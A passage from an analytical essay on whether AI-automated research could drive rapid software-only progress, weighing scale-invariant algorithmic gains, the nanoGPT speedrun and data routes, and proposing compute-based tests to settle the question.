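For the second route, five orders of magnitude would take 17 separate gains of 2× if they multiplied cleanly, but gains overlap. In ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the logarithm of the combined gain was only about two thirds of what the separate gains predicted. At that rate, a company would need about 25 gains of 2×, or about 95 of 1.2×, within a year. Ho's doubt is more persuasive here than for the first route, because scale-invariant gains show up in small experiments that thousands of academics and hobbyists can run, and most of the scale-invariant gains found so far have been small.

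Still, small gains can add up quickly when many people work on one problem. The nanoGPT speedrun became about 31× faster in under two years through 77 records that averaged gains of less than 5%. Some of that speedup came from faster code, which has a ceiling, and the contest covers only one small model.

Better data might offer a third route. Ho wonders whether reinforcement learning environments alone could drive an explosion. One reader of the essay replied that companies will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on such environments by the time AI can automate research, which would leave less to gain.

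### Evidence that could separate the two views

The most obvious test would be whether software progress slows when training runs stop growing, but it would have little statistical power. In the split above, freezing the size of training runs would reduce measured progress from 3× to about 2× a year, while published estimates of the current rate range from about 1.1× to 300×.

A more informative test would be to retrain models with recently adopted innovations at several sizes, including sizes that were at the frontier a few years earlier. If many of the innovations were worthless at the old frontier but valuable at the current one, that would suggest Tillman's pools are real. If almost all of them would have worked years earlier, as the Transformer would have, then more compute has mostly enlarged gains that were already available, and freezing compute at a high level would not leave behind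 a special stock of ideas.

Ho and Whitfill suggest looking at whether software progress comes mostly from companies with a lot of compute. If it does, that would be only weak evidence that discovery needs scale. Those companies also hire many of the best researchers, and they may pay more attention to ideas they have already tested at their own scale.

A company could also estimate how many good ideas its small tests miss. In the illustration above, about 3.6 million ideas a year fail the first test. Retraining 900 of them, chosen at random, at 10²³ FLOP would use a tenth of the year's experiment compute. If nine beat the baseline, about 1% of the rejected ideas, or some 36,000 a year, would be good ideas that the small tests missed.

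That result would confirm the second step of the case against software-only acceleration but undermine its conclusion. Finding each missed idea by random retesting would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of a frontier run, so the company could find about 90 a year if it used its entire experiment budget on the search. If none of the 900 succeeded, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is more than 10,000 missed ideas, but finding each one would take at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could then find at most about 30 a year, and whether that was enough would depend on how much each idea was worth at the scale where the chip supply was frozen.
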